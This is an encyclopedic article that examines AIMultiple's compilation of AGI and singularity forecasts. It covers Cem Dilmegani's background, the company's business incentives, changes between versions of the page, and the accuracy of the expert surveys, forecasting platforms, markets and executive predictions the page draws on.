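# Cem Dilmegani and AIMultiple's compilations of AGI and singularity forecasts

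## Cem Dilmegani, AIMultiple and the history of the forecast page

Cem Dilmegani is the principal analyst of AIMultiple, a commercial research site for companies that buy software and AI tools. Outside that market, he is known mainly for a web page that collects forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. The page defines AGI as an AI system that matches human cognitive abilities across all tasks. AIMultiple first published the page in 2017 and has revised it since, and the press often quotes its figures. The 9 November 2026 version, Dilmegani's *AGI/Singularity*, advertises 10,000 predictions in its title and gives "between late 2020s and early 2030s" as the date.

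The page is a secondary work that compiles forecasts published by others. Some come from primary surveys, in which researchers question AI specialists themselves. Others come from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, which pool their users' probability estimates, and from prediction markets such as Kalshi, where users trade on outcomes and observers read the prices as probabilities. Dilmegani also includes statements by well-known individuals, many of them heads of AI companies. These sources disagree by decades, so a reader's impression depends a good deal on what the compiler puts at the top.

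### Career

The main source for Dilmegani's career is *Cem Dilmegani*, a profile published by his employer, AIMultiple. According to the profile, he graduated in computer engineering from Bogazici University in Istanbul in 2007, having studied machine learning when it was commonly called data mining, and earned an MBA from Columbia Business School in 2012. He advised companies on technology at the consultancies McKinsey & Company and Altman Solon for more than a decade. He also ran technology strategy and procurement for a telecoms operator, and led commercial growth at Hypatos, a startup that uses deep learning to process documents. AIMultiple credits him with helping to take Hypatos from nothing to a seven-digit annual revenue and a nine-digit valuation within two years.

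Dilmegani's listed outside publications are a 2014 McKinsey report on digitising the public sector, written with Bengi Korkmaz and Martin Lundqvist, and an *International Banker* article on the banking jobs that AI puts at risk. His background is that of someone who knows how companies choose technology. It includes no published research on forecasting, though for compiling forecasts that matters less than reading other people's studies carefully.

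AIMultiple dates its founding team to 2017 and the company itself to 2019. Dilmegani has been its principal analyst since 2017 and may well have been one of the founders, but neither the company's history nor his profile lists him as one.

### What AIMultiple publishes and sells

AIMultiple claims about 300,000 visitors a month and roughly a thousand research articles. More than a hundred of these are benchmarks, in which its staff compare competing products by running them on the same tasks. The forecast page appears alongside articles on price-monitoring tools, VPN providers and alternatives to Windows Task Scheduler. The company has its head office in Singapore and a regional office in Estonia. Its employees work remotely and own the whole company.

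AIMultiple's articles are free to read. Its *The Economics Behind Objective Analysis* explains that the company's income comes partly from software vendors and AI companies that subscribe to a benchmarking service. A subscriber receives detailed results, new tests after its major releases, and a link on its product's name. Its product can enter a benchmark even with too few users to qualify otherwise, and goes to the top of any list for which AIMultiple has no performance data. Subscribers cannot withdraw from a benchmark or influence the results, and AIMultiple promises to disclose the relationship wherever it mentions them. The company also earns money from consulting for technology users and from providing market data and company checks to investors. It also offers a paid tier, which *The Data Behind Our Benchmarks* describes as access to raw data, alerts and help from researchers.

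The forecast page also serves AIMultiple's business. It offers ready-made citations in several formats and advises that pasting the linked version "preserves the backlink", a link from another site that search engines treat as a sign of standing. A button lets readers make AIMultiple a preferred source in Google's results. Directly after the arguments that AGI is impossible, AIMultiple offers to automate one of the reader's business processes with AI agents for free. A round number that journalists can quote and link to brings readers to a site that sells visibility to vendors. That gives AIMultiple a reason to keep the page updated and to prefer a striking headline.

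A more direct conflict of interest is possible in principle, because AIMultiple lists "frontier labs", the companies that build the most advanced AI models, among its types of subscriber, and the heads of such companies made several of the forecasts. The advertisement for the paid tier shows four customers, BrightData, Creatio, NinjaOne and Stonebranch. None of them is a frontier lab, and nothing suggests that a customer has influenced the page. AIMultiple has also simplified its rules on such conflicts. In the changelog of *Research Integrity Through Independence and Transparency*, it reports removing a section on private shareholdings in February 2026 because its analysts no longer held shares in private companies that were its customers.

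AIMultiple's *Editorial policy*, dating from July 2024, sets out a strict process in which an industry analyst drafts each article and is credited as "Researcher", a second analyst reviews it without credit, and Dilmegani finalises it as "Author". The company also commits to using sources that Wikipedia's guidelines consider reliable. Those guidelines exclude Wikipedia itself, but the November 2026 forecast page cites it in five notes.

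### Writing on bias and ethics

AIMultiple covers AI ethics in the same practical format as its software guides. In the July 2025 version of *Bias in AI*, it promised examples of biased systems and six ways to fix them. It drew the examples from outside case studies. In one, from 2023, the University of Washington spent three months assessing how useful AI tools were to people with disabilities, with mixed results.

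A year later the article opened with AIMultiple's own test, a kind of original measurement that the forecast page does not attempt. In *Bias in AI*, Dilmegani describes questions that gave people's race, nationality, religion or sexuality and asked who the suspect or perpetrator might be. The team asked the models the same questions in open-ended and multiple-choice form. The models showed less bias when they could answer freely, but their ranking stayed the same. One likely reason for the lower bias is that a list of options pushes a model towards choosing somebody, while an open question lets it say that the facts do not point to anyone. If so, the test's format partly determines how much bias is measured but has less effect on how the models rank.

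The forecast page gives less room to the ethics of AGI. It mentions alignment, the research field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend, in a passage on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Dilmegani also suggests that some who claim to fear AI may stand to profit from regulation or attention. He gives more space to the paper *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* objects that the goal creates an illusion of consensus and shuts out marginalised communities and researchers with few resources. The 2 May 2025 version of Dilmegani's page, *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?*, also included the paper's remedies: specific goals, a plurality of approaches and wider participation. By November 2026, only the call for specific, measurable and transparent goals remained.

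### AGI, singularity and the 50% year

The page's title joins two ideas, AGI and the singularity, with a slash. AGI is a level of ability, while the singularity is a hypothetical period of very rapid growth in machine intelligence, in which AI systems improve themselves and each improvement speeds up the next. AGI might set off such a period, but it might also arrive long before one or without one. The May 2025 version of the page lists the inventor Ray Kurzweil's separate forecasts of AGI by 2029 and a singularity by 2045.

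Elsewhere the page treats AGI and the singularity as the same thing. The April 2024 copy of AIMultiple's *When will singularity happen?* introduces singularity as "also called Artificial General Intelligence or AGI", and the phrase is still in the November 2026 copy. There, the main chart is introduced as showing the year of the singularity, but the notes on method describe it as showing the year of AGI. The glossary adds that people use "AGI and especially superintelligence" for the same event as the singularity, then defines superintelligence as a stage beyond AGI. In January 2024 a reader called Tsubame asked, "Are you calling the realization of AGI the singularity?", and no reply appears under the question. The confusion makes a difference of years, since the November 2026 list of individual forecasts puts Kurzweil's 2045 date for the singularity next to other people's dates for AGI.

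Two of the surveys on the page use a third term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Both are rounds of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in which the research group AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) is the journal article on the 2023 round. HLMI exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a higher bar than matching human abilities, because a system could equal people at everything and still cost too much to replace them. The same person, with the same view of the technology, can therefore give a later date for HLMI than for AGI.

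Most of these forecasts can be reduced to a 50% year, the year by which a person or group thinks an event has an even chance of having happened. Someone whose 50% year for AGI is 2047 thinks AGI is as likely to arrive by then as to arrive later or never. They are not predicting that it will arrive in 2047, and they may see a substantial chance of it arriving decades earlier or later.

### Versions of the page

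The 2017 date comes from Bardia Eshghi, who told a reader in a September 2023 reply on behalf of AIMultiple that the page was first published in mid-2017. In a January 2021 comment, a reader scoffed at people who expected AGI in 2060, and Dilmegani replied that he would be happy to live to see 2060, which suggests that the page already featured that date.

Dilmegani also took corrections well in the comments. In 2019, a reader disputed a claim about humanity's share of the planet's biomass, and AIMultiple thanked him. By April 2024 the claim covered only mammals, and by May 2025 it was gone. In November 2021, another reader pointed out that Patrick Winston, a former head of MIT's AI laboratory, had probably been joking when he put human-level AI 20 years away. Dilmegani replied, "We should have read the source more carefully", and reworded the entry.

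| Version | Evidence claimed | Surveys | Answer to "when?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | about 1,700 participants | 5 | before the end of the century |
| 2 May 2025 | 8,590 predictions | 10 or 15 | researchers around 2040, entrepreneurs around 2030 |
| Early 2026 | 9,800 predictions | 8 | – |
| 9 November 2026 | 10,000 predictions | 11 | late 2020s to early 2030s |

The survey evidence in the April 2024 copy was already out of date. All five surveys on the page predated OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which changed many researchers' expectations. They had 21, 550, 352, 32 and 738 participants, 1,693 in total, and the most recent took place in the summer of 2022. AI Impacts had surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, more than the five surveys combined, and published the results in January 2024, but the page did not yet include them. The only forecast on the page that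 reflected the new language models was a 2023 remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AGI could take 5 to 20 years. The answer "before the end of the century" was cautious, which was appropriate given the age of the evidence.

By May 2025 the page's title had changed from "expert opinions" to "predictions", which was necessary because the total now included Metaculus users. The page gave the number of surveys as 15 in one passage and 10 in another, and its introduction mentioned insights from five. Its answer on whether AGI will come at all had also strengthened from "yes", according to most experts, to "inevitable". Its answer on timing was still the most informative it has given, because it listed separate dates for researchers and entrepreneurs. The researchers' date of "around 2040" seems to rest on a misreported result from the 2023 ESPAI, whose 50% year is 2047.

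By November 2026, AIMultiple had corrected that figure and made the page more open. The suggested citation lists Sıla Ermut, the AIMultiple analyst who does the research for the page, as co-author with Dilmegani. Readers can download 274 data points, and AIMultiple says it began sharing datasets in May 2026. A changelog lists 32 updates, but an entry such as "Updated the number of analyzed predictions in the introduction" omits both the old and new numbers.

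Some of the updates are superficial. In May 2025 Dilmegani wrote that newer models "like Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1" could complete tasks that take a person nearly an hour. The November 2026 version names Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 instead, but the task length is still nearly an hour. According to the same paragraph, the length of such tasks doubles roughly every seven months. At that rate, one hour would have grown to about six in the eighteen months between the two versions.

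The larger change is in the answer at the top of the page, which moved earlier, to the late 2020s and early 2030s, even though the range in which the page places most surveys' 50% years went from 2040–2061 to 2047–2061 with the ESPAI figure corrected. Newer surveys do not explain the earlier answer. The latest one on the page, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026 with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has a median expert 50% year of 2050. Metaculus users' dates also moved later between the two versions, from 2026 to 2028 for a first "weakly general" AI and from 2030 to 2033 for a general one.

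The forecasts that did move much closer came from company heads. In the page's list, Sam Altman of OpenAI went from 2035 to the end of 2026, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind went from 2035 to 2028–2029. The new headline fits their dates and those on Metaculus, which were already early, but not the surveys, which the opening answer still included in May 2025.

Dilmegani does not explain why platforms and entrepreneurs should now outweigh thousands of surveyed researchers, though the nearer date may turn out to be the better forecast. He gives reasons for caution himself, noting that entrepreneurs "benefit from increased interest in AI" and listing past predictions that did not come true. The page still includes the range of 2047 to 2061 in its section on surveys, below the answer that most visitors will read first.

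## Expert surveys: what the page reports and what they found

Surveys of AI researchers are the oldest evidence on AIMultiple's page, and the easiest to check because most have a published paper. In the November 2026 version, Dilmegani describes nine that asked about dates, from a questionnaire at a 2009 conference to a LEAP round in spring 2026. Most of the current figures match the originals. The errors are usually about how many people answered or what exactly they were predicting, and AIMultiple has since corrected several of them.

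The early samples were small. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports 170 replies from 2012 and 2013, and summarises an earlier survey by Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, whose 21 respondents were attending AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues instead surveyed authors at the main machine-learning conferences. Their survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), became the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey that Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran in late 2019. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* report the next two ESPAI rounds.

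AIMultiple's account is the source for the table's rows on LEAP, Ross Gruetzemacher's 2018 survey and the 2019 survey of 32 researchers, and for the number of replies to Zhang's survey.

| Survey | Who replied | Response rate | Milestone | 50% year | What AIMultiple wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 conference participants | unknown | Turing test; third-grade exam; Nobel-level research | 2040; 2030; 2045 | around 2050, "plausibly sooner" |
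| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | 31% | most human professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2040 | 2040–2050, from 550 participants |
| ESPAI 2016 | 352 authors at two conferences | 21% | HLMI | 2061 | 2060 |
| Gruetzemacher, 2018 | 165 AI experts | – | 99% of paid tasks, at least as well as an average human | 2068 | 2068 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019 | 296 AI researchers | – | every or almost every task that humans can do now | 2060 | 2060 |
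| 2019 researcher survey | 32 AI researchers | – | singularity | – | 45% before 2060, 34% after, 21% never |
| ESPAI 2022 | 738 authors at two conferences | 17% | HLMI | 2059, later recalculated as 2060 | 2059 |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2,778 authors at six venues | 15% | HLMI | 2047 | 2040 in May 2025, 2047 in November 2026 |
| LEAP Wave 8, 2026 | 205 experts | – | half of the panel agrees that AGI exists, assuming that it arrives | 2050 | 2050 |

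Only some participants in the ESPAI surveys estimated when HLMI would arrive, because each participant receives a random selection of the questions. In 2023, 1,714 of the 2,778 participants answered the HLMI question, compared with 461 of 738 in 2022 and about 259 of 352 in 2016. AIMultiple writes that AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers "on when AGI might be achieved", but that figure includes about a thousand people who gave no date for HLMI.

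### Errors and corrections

AIMultiple's most consequential error was giving 2040 as the forecast date from the 2023 ESPAI. It cited the right source, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), but the date there is 2047.

The wrong figure may come from one of the two ways AI Impacts asked about HLMI. It asked half of the participants how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and the other half how likely HLMI was to exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the first group gave HLMI a 50% chance after 17 years, in 2040, and the second after 34 years, in 2057. AI Impacts weights the two groups equally, which gives a combined date of 2047. Using only the first group's answers would give the more optimistic date, 2040. The wrong figure could also come from Müller and Bostrom's median,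 which is also 2040.

The mistake spread to Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026*, which said scientists generally expected the singularity before 2040. AIMultiple has since corrected the entry, but a passage on probabilistic forecasting still uses "a 50% probability by 2040" as its example of a consensus.

AIMultiple has not corrected its count of 550 participants in Müller and Bostrom's survey. Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people and received 170 replies. The mistake is understandable because they write of "ca. 550 participants" when describing the invitations. The number of people who replied may be slightly lower than 170, because some belonged to more than one of the four groups and their replies counted once for each.

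The make-up of the groups matters more than the total number of replies. The replies came from 43 participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 72 participants in conferences on AGI, 26 members of the Greek AI association and 29 of the hundred most cited authors in the field. The AGI group's median 50% year was 2040, the same as the overall median, while the other groups' medians were between 2048 and 2050. Toby Walsh, who ran a later survey, pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only the 29 were leading AI experts, and that people who work on AGI might be inclined to expect it early. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) also notes, in its review of earlier surveys, that the AGI groups gave the earliest forecasts.

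The same imbalance affects the forecasts of superintelligence. AIMultiple reports that most experts expect superintelligence relatively soon after AGI, with a 75% chance within 30 years. The median was 90% in the AGI group and 50% among the most cited authors.

In April 2024, AIMultiple also misreported probabilities as shares of participants. It wrote that 10% of participants thought AGI likely by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Müller and Bostrom had asked each person for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, then taken the median year for each probability. Their figure for 2022 means that half of the people who gave a year saw at least a 10% chance by then, and somebody could hold that view while thinking AGI very unlikely by 2022. AIMultiple's statement about 2040 was still roughly correct, because about half did see at least a 50% chance by then,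 which may be why the error was easy to miss.

AIMultiple had restored the probabilities by May 2025, though it still makes a similar mistake in its entry for *Forecasting AI Progress*, writing that "half of the respondents" expect the milestone before 2060. But Zhang and colleagues report that respondents in aggregate gave it a 50% chance by that year. The share of people who expect the milestone can differ a good deal from the average probability they give it. If four in ten were certain it would happen by then and the rest gave it a one-in-six chance, the average would be 50% even though most respondents thought it unlikely.

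The April 2024 copy also claimed that a majority in every survey expected the singularity before 2060. But in the survey of 32 researchers, which the page listed, 45% gave a date before 2060. The share is 57% if the 21% who said "never" are excluded, but "never" is also a forecast. The claim was gone by May 2025.

AIMultiple also describes an August 2025 report called "The road to artificial general intelligence", which it credits to MIT. The report appears to be by MIT Technology Review Insights, a publishing arm of the magazine, and to repeat figures from the 2023 ESPAI. In Dilmegani's summary, the report gives a 50% chance of several milestones by 2028 and forecasts that machines will surpass people at all economically valuable tasks by around 2047. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* contains the same two dates and came out earlier, as a preprint in January 2024, so both mentions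 of 2047 on the page probably come from the same survey.

The milestones in ESPAI included building a website that takes payments, writing a song that could pass for a popular musician's and fine-tuning a language model. In its summary of the report, AIMultiple instead describes them as "knowledge transfer and broad reasoning", which sound much closer to AGI.

A 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) conducted its own survey but did not ask when AGI would arrive. Of the 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to lead to AGI. In May 2025, Dilmegani listed the survey first among those that estimated when AGI would arrive, though he noted in the entry that the panel had not asked for a timeline. He has since moved it to a section for other comments.

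The remaining differences are minor:

- AIMultiple's "around 2050" for AGI-09 is later than all three of the 50% years that Müller and Bostrom list for it.
- It dates the 2016 ESPAI to May 2017, when the paper came out.
- It writes that experts in 2022 predicted which factors would matter most for AI progress. AI Impacts had asked how much less progress the previous decade would have seen with less of each.
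- It still quotes a gap of 44 years between Asian and North American researchers in 2016. In 2023, people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI only 11 years earlier than everyone else.

### Why the dates do not form a trend

In May 2026 a reader called Ellis asked why the scientists' date on the page's chart had moved from 2045 in 2012 to 2068 in 2018. Sıla Ermut replied in September that researchers had by then seen how hard general intelligence was and may have become more cautious. This is possible, but the two dates cannot show it, because they are forecasts of different events by different people.

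The 2045 date looks like the midpoint of the 2040 to 2050 range that Müller and Bostrom give in their summary. Their respondents estimated when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions, while Gruetzemacher's estimated when systems would be able to perform 99% of the tasks people are paid for. "Most" could mean anything above half, and Müller and Bostrom admit they should have specified what they meant. The last few per cent of tasks are also likely to be the hardest, so someone whose views had not changed between 2012 and 2018 could easily have given a later date for the 99%.

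Who is surveyed can matter even more. In 2006, many prominent AI researchers attended AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College, where 123 people answered a question about when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. According to Müller and Bostrom, who obtained the unpublished results, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% "never". Three years later, participants in AGI-09 gave a 50% chance of Nobel-level research by AI by 2045. AI researchers are unlikely to have changed their minds that quickly, so the two conferences probably attracted different people.

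Surveying the same people again is a better way to test whether researchers became more cautious. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2019 with some of the 2016 respondents, and *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that the group's 50% year moved from 2062 to 2076. That is the direction Ermut suggested, but the group was small and the change was not statistically significant. Researchers new to the survey held views similar to those of the 2016 respondents. AI Impacts also warns that Zhang and colleagues reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI.

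The wording of ESPAI hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 rounds, and the forecast date moved by one year, from 2061 to 2060. Researchers' expectations therefore seem to have stayed fairly flat. These surveys don't support a delay of 23 years.

LEAP's date of 2050 is no better as evidence that experts have become more cautious since the 2023 ESPAI. Dilmegani reports that the experts forecast when half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be well after it is developed. Their dates also assume that AGI will eventually arrive, which makes them earlier than unconditional forecasts would be. The median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Someone who shared those forecasts but gave AGI only a two-thirds chance of ever arriving would put the overall chance at 50% by 2065, since three-quarters of two-thirds is a half.

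The other surveys handled "never" answers differently. Müller and Bostrom left them out of their medians. AI Impacts treated them as dates 100 million years away, so they count in ESPAI's result.

### Before and after ChatGPT

The 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI are much easier to compare. AI Impacts asked nearly the same questions in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in between. The 50% year for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. AI Impacts had widened the sample from two publication venues to six, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that participants from the original two had very similar opinions to the full sample. AIMultiple is therefore right that timelines shortened after ChatGPT, and these two surveys are the best evidence for it on the page.

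Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both rounds, researchers moved 21 earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year. Distant dates are easier to move than near ones, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, researchers seem to have changed their general view of AI more than their expectations of what it would soon be able to do.

### How reliable are the surveys?

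Most people who receive these surveys do not answer them. In 2023 the response rate was 15%, and AI Impacts found that authors with over 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person it contacted. This probably had little effect on the results, because forecast dates for HLMI did not differ significantly by citation count. AI Impacts also kept its invitations vague so that the subject would not attract or deter people, and it found no large bias when it checked.

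Non-response was a bigger concern for Müller and Bostrom's survey. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to fill in what he called "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 other people who had not replied and got three answers. These gave no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but three are too few to settle the matter.

The wording of the question has a larger effect. ESPAI asks some participants about HLMI and others about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so the two should arrive at about the same time. In 2023, however, the 50% year was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation.

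AI Impacts does not know why. Before estimating a date for full automation, participants considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Participants may also have thought more about physical work, or about when employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions were to ignore adoption. AIMultiple leaves out the date of 2116, so its range of 2047 to 2061 for most surveys does not show the 69-year disagreement within a single questionnaire.

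Researchers also combine the answers in different ways. Müller and Bostrom's median is 2040, but the mean of the same answers is 2081 because some people chose dates far in the future. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's three answers to estimate that person's probability of HLMI by any given year. It then averages the curves and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%. This method is reasonable, but the result is not the date a typical participant would give.

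AI researchers' recent forecasts have underestimated the pace of progress. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts. The public and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more bullish than most but had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

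The 2023 ESPAI includes a similar forecasting error. Participants thought AI would not have an even chance of proving theorems that the top mathematics journals would publish until 2045, but AI systems were already doing so in 2026.

These results are a good reason to expect HLMI before 2047, though they do not show how much earlier. AI has advanced unusually fast in mathematics, and HLMI also requires machines to do physical work more cheaply than people. In 2023 the same researchers thought machines were 17 years from being able to wire a new house, and a mathematics test cannot show whether that forecast was wrong too.

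## Forecasting platforms, markets and individuals, and how the page combines them

The early dates behind AIMultiple's headline of "late 2020s and early 2030s" come from forecasting platforms, prediction markets and well-known individuals. In the November 2026 version, Dilmegani describes Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi as prediction markets where people trade "for profit or reputation". That is accurate for Kalshi, where traders use real money, and Manifold, where they use play money, but Metaculus isn't a market. AI Impacts explains that Metaculus scores its users' forecasts and uses a model to combine them, giving some users more weight than others.

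Dilmegani also includes Polymarket (another real-money market) and Samotsvety Forecasting, a small team with a strong record in forecasting competitions. The table shows his figures, which all date from August 2026 except Samotsvety's.

| Source | People | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 1,800 | first "weakly general" AI | 2028 |
| Metaculus | 180 | AI passes a long, informed Turing test | 2029 |
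| Metaculus | 1,900 | first general AI | 2033 |
| Manifold | over 1,100 | AI passes a high-quality Turing test | 2034 |
| Kalshi | – | OpenAI achieves AGI by 2030 | 45% |
| Polymarket | – | OpenAI achieves AGI by 2027 | 9% |
| Samotsvety | 8 | AGI | 50% by 2041 |

### Metaculus

"Weakly general" AI is a lower bar than AGI as AIMultiple defines it. A user named Anthony posted the question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), in January 2020. According to *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a single system has to pass a Turing test, score at least 600 on the mathematics section of the SAT, do well on a set of language puzzles, and play the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The post calls this easier than being fully human-level. AI systems that prove research-level theorems can certainly manage SAT mathematics, so the question probably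 remains open because of the other tasks, or because nobody has shown one system doing all four. The question about general AI has harder criteria, including a two-hour Turing test and a robotics task, assembling a complicated model car.

One of AIMultiple's Metaculus figures was out of date by the November update. In late October 2026, Metaculus users expected weakly general AI in September 2027 and general AI in November 2030, more than two years earlier than the 2033 on the page. AIMultiple labels its figures as August ones, so the gap comes from how quickly these forecasts can move and not from a misreading.

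A single date also leaves out how unsure the forecasters are. The middle half of the forecast for general AI ran from March 2028 to October 2036. A year earlier, it had run from October 2028 to June 2045. The early end moved about half a year earlier and the late end almost nine years earlier, so users mainly became less inclined to expect a very long wait. *Forecasting AGI*, a post on the Alignment Forum that compares many such questions, suggests why the forecasts have a long tail. If AGI hasn't arrived by about 2029, it may be harder to build than people expected, and governments will have had more time to regulate it or agree on a pause.

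The May 2025 version gave the wrong date for a Metaculus forecast. Dilmegani wrote that 1,563 participants had answered the weakly general question "in 2020" and predicted 2026, but 2020 was the year the question opened. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the forecast was 2050 in early 2020 and 2036 by February 2021, and that it later rose to 2042 before falling to January 2026. A copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* with 1,554 forecasters, nine fewer than in AIMultiple's count, has a median of December 2026. AIMultiple had evidently copied the then-current forecast and dated it to the year the question opened. A reader would have concluded that forecasters in 2020 already expected AGI in 2026, when their forecast had since fallen by more than two decades. The November 2026 version no longer has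 this error.

The page still includes a 2022 question that 81 people answered, with a result of 2035. They were predicting when top forecasters would expect AGI as of July 2022, rather than giving their own dates for AGI.

Dilmegani's passage on superintelligence relies on Müller and Bostrom's survey from 2012 and 2013, and he leaves out a Metaculus question that would have updated it. In late October, the median forecast of 357 Metaculus users was that the first superintelligent AI would follow weakly general AI by 28 months. Twenty-eight months after September 2027 is January 2030, ten months before Metaculus's date for general AI. Medians can't strictly be added this way, and far fewer people answered the question about superintelligence, but forecasts from separate questions on one site still don't necessarily fit into one timeline.

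### Manifold, Kalshi and Polymarket

Manifold's *AGI When?* resolves to the year when an AI system can pass a high-quality, adversarial Turing test, in which the judges try to expose the machine. AIMultiple gives the forecast as 2034. An undated copy of the market shows 2046, and The Information reported that traders on Manifold thought AGI equally likely to come before or after 2036. Part of the gap may be because the 2046 figure is an expected year, which is an average, and a few very late years can pull an average well past the midpoint.

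The Turing test is also a debatable stand-in for AGI. Samotsvety used a Turing test too, and a commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* objected that AI might transform the economy long before it could pass as a person, or that a system could pass and change little because of regulation or because it cost too much to replace human workers.

The Kalshi and Polymarket figures are probabilities about one company. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, which offers the Kalshi contract, states the rule: it pays out if OpenAI announces by 31 December 2029 that it has attained AGI. Polymarket's question is also about an announcement. Dilmegani shortens both to OpenAI "achieving" AGI, and the difference matters for several reasons:

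- Another company could get there first. The Information noted that two Manifold markets had Google DeepMind as the favourite, and in that case AGI could arrive without the Kalshi contract paying anything.
- OpenAI could build AGI and keep quiet about it, or announce it on a definition that few others accept.
- The announcement has commercial consequences. Dilmegani himself writes that AGI would end the exclusive partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft.

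AIMultiple's chart plots years, but Kalshi, one of its listed sources, gives a probability of 45% by 2030. Dilmegani doesn't explain how he converts this to a year. One way would be to extend the prices until they reach 50%. Solflare's copy of the market has 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030, and at that rate of nine percentage points a year, the price would reach 50% in the second half of 2030. But it might never reach 50%, since traders may think another company will be first.

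### Samotsvety

AIMultiple dates Samotsvety's forecast to January 2026, but the post it cites, *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, appears to date from January 2023. If so, the eight forecasters made their forecasts before OpenAI released GPT-4, and their estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by 2041 is not evidence of what they think now.

The wrong date also changes what other figures mean. Dilmegani reports a 10% probability of AGI "in 2026", as though the forecasters were looking at the year ahead, but a forecast made in January 2023 would have covered the whole period up to 2026. He also compares the forecast with one from 2022, when the team gave AGI a 32% chance within 20 years. By his dating, the team took about four years to move from 32% to roughly 50%, but if the later forecast dates from January 2023, the shift took a year at most and was much sharper. The mistake probably doesn't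 affect the chart, because the notes on method list only Manifold, Kalshi and Metaculus under prediction markets.

### Named individuals

AI Impacts has found that people who make public statements about AI timelines tend to predict earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. One likely reason is that people who expect AGI soon have more to announce than people who expect it in 40 years. A list of public statements would therefore lean early even without commercial incentives, and several people on AIMultiple's list run AI companies.

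AIMultiple usually replaces an individual's forecast when a newer one appears.

| Person | May 2025 version | November 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2026 | 2027 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2035 | end of 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 2035 | 2030, then 2028–2029 |
| Elon Musk | 2026 | 2026 |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2032, previously 2045 | 2045 |

When AIMultiple replaces a forecast, the list stays current, but readers can no longer check the old forecast against what happened. It removed Amodei's 2026 date before that year was over, and the changelog describes his prediction as "added", although he was on the list by May 2025. Hassabis's entry is better, because it keeps his January 2026 estimate of a 50% chance by 2030 next to the shorter one he gave in October. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review on the forum LessWrong, goes further and marks old predictions as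 right or wrong. One commenter there suggested recording how often each forecaster was right and whether their errors were too fast or too slow. AIMultiple could do this for its own list, because it has been collecting predictions since 2017. Its examples of past over-optimism include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists, but none of the AGI dates it has replaced.

Some of the changes also reflect a difference in what is being forecast. Dilmegani took Altman's 2035 date from his 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age", in which Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Two thousand days from then would be 2030 and four thousand would be 2035, so the entry used a late reading of a vague phrase. Altman's newer forecast is that by the end of 2026 OpenAI will have built something in-house that he would call AGI, which the company defines as a system that outperforms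 people at most economically valuable work. That is a lower bar than superintelligence, so although he may have become more optimistic, the apparent jump of nine years can't show by how much.

Altman's forecast also looks very different from Polymarket's 9% for almost the same period. The two are compatible, since OpenAI could have such a system internally without announcing it. But traders who believed his forecast would probably have put the chance of an announcement above 9%.

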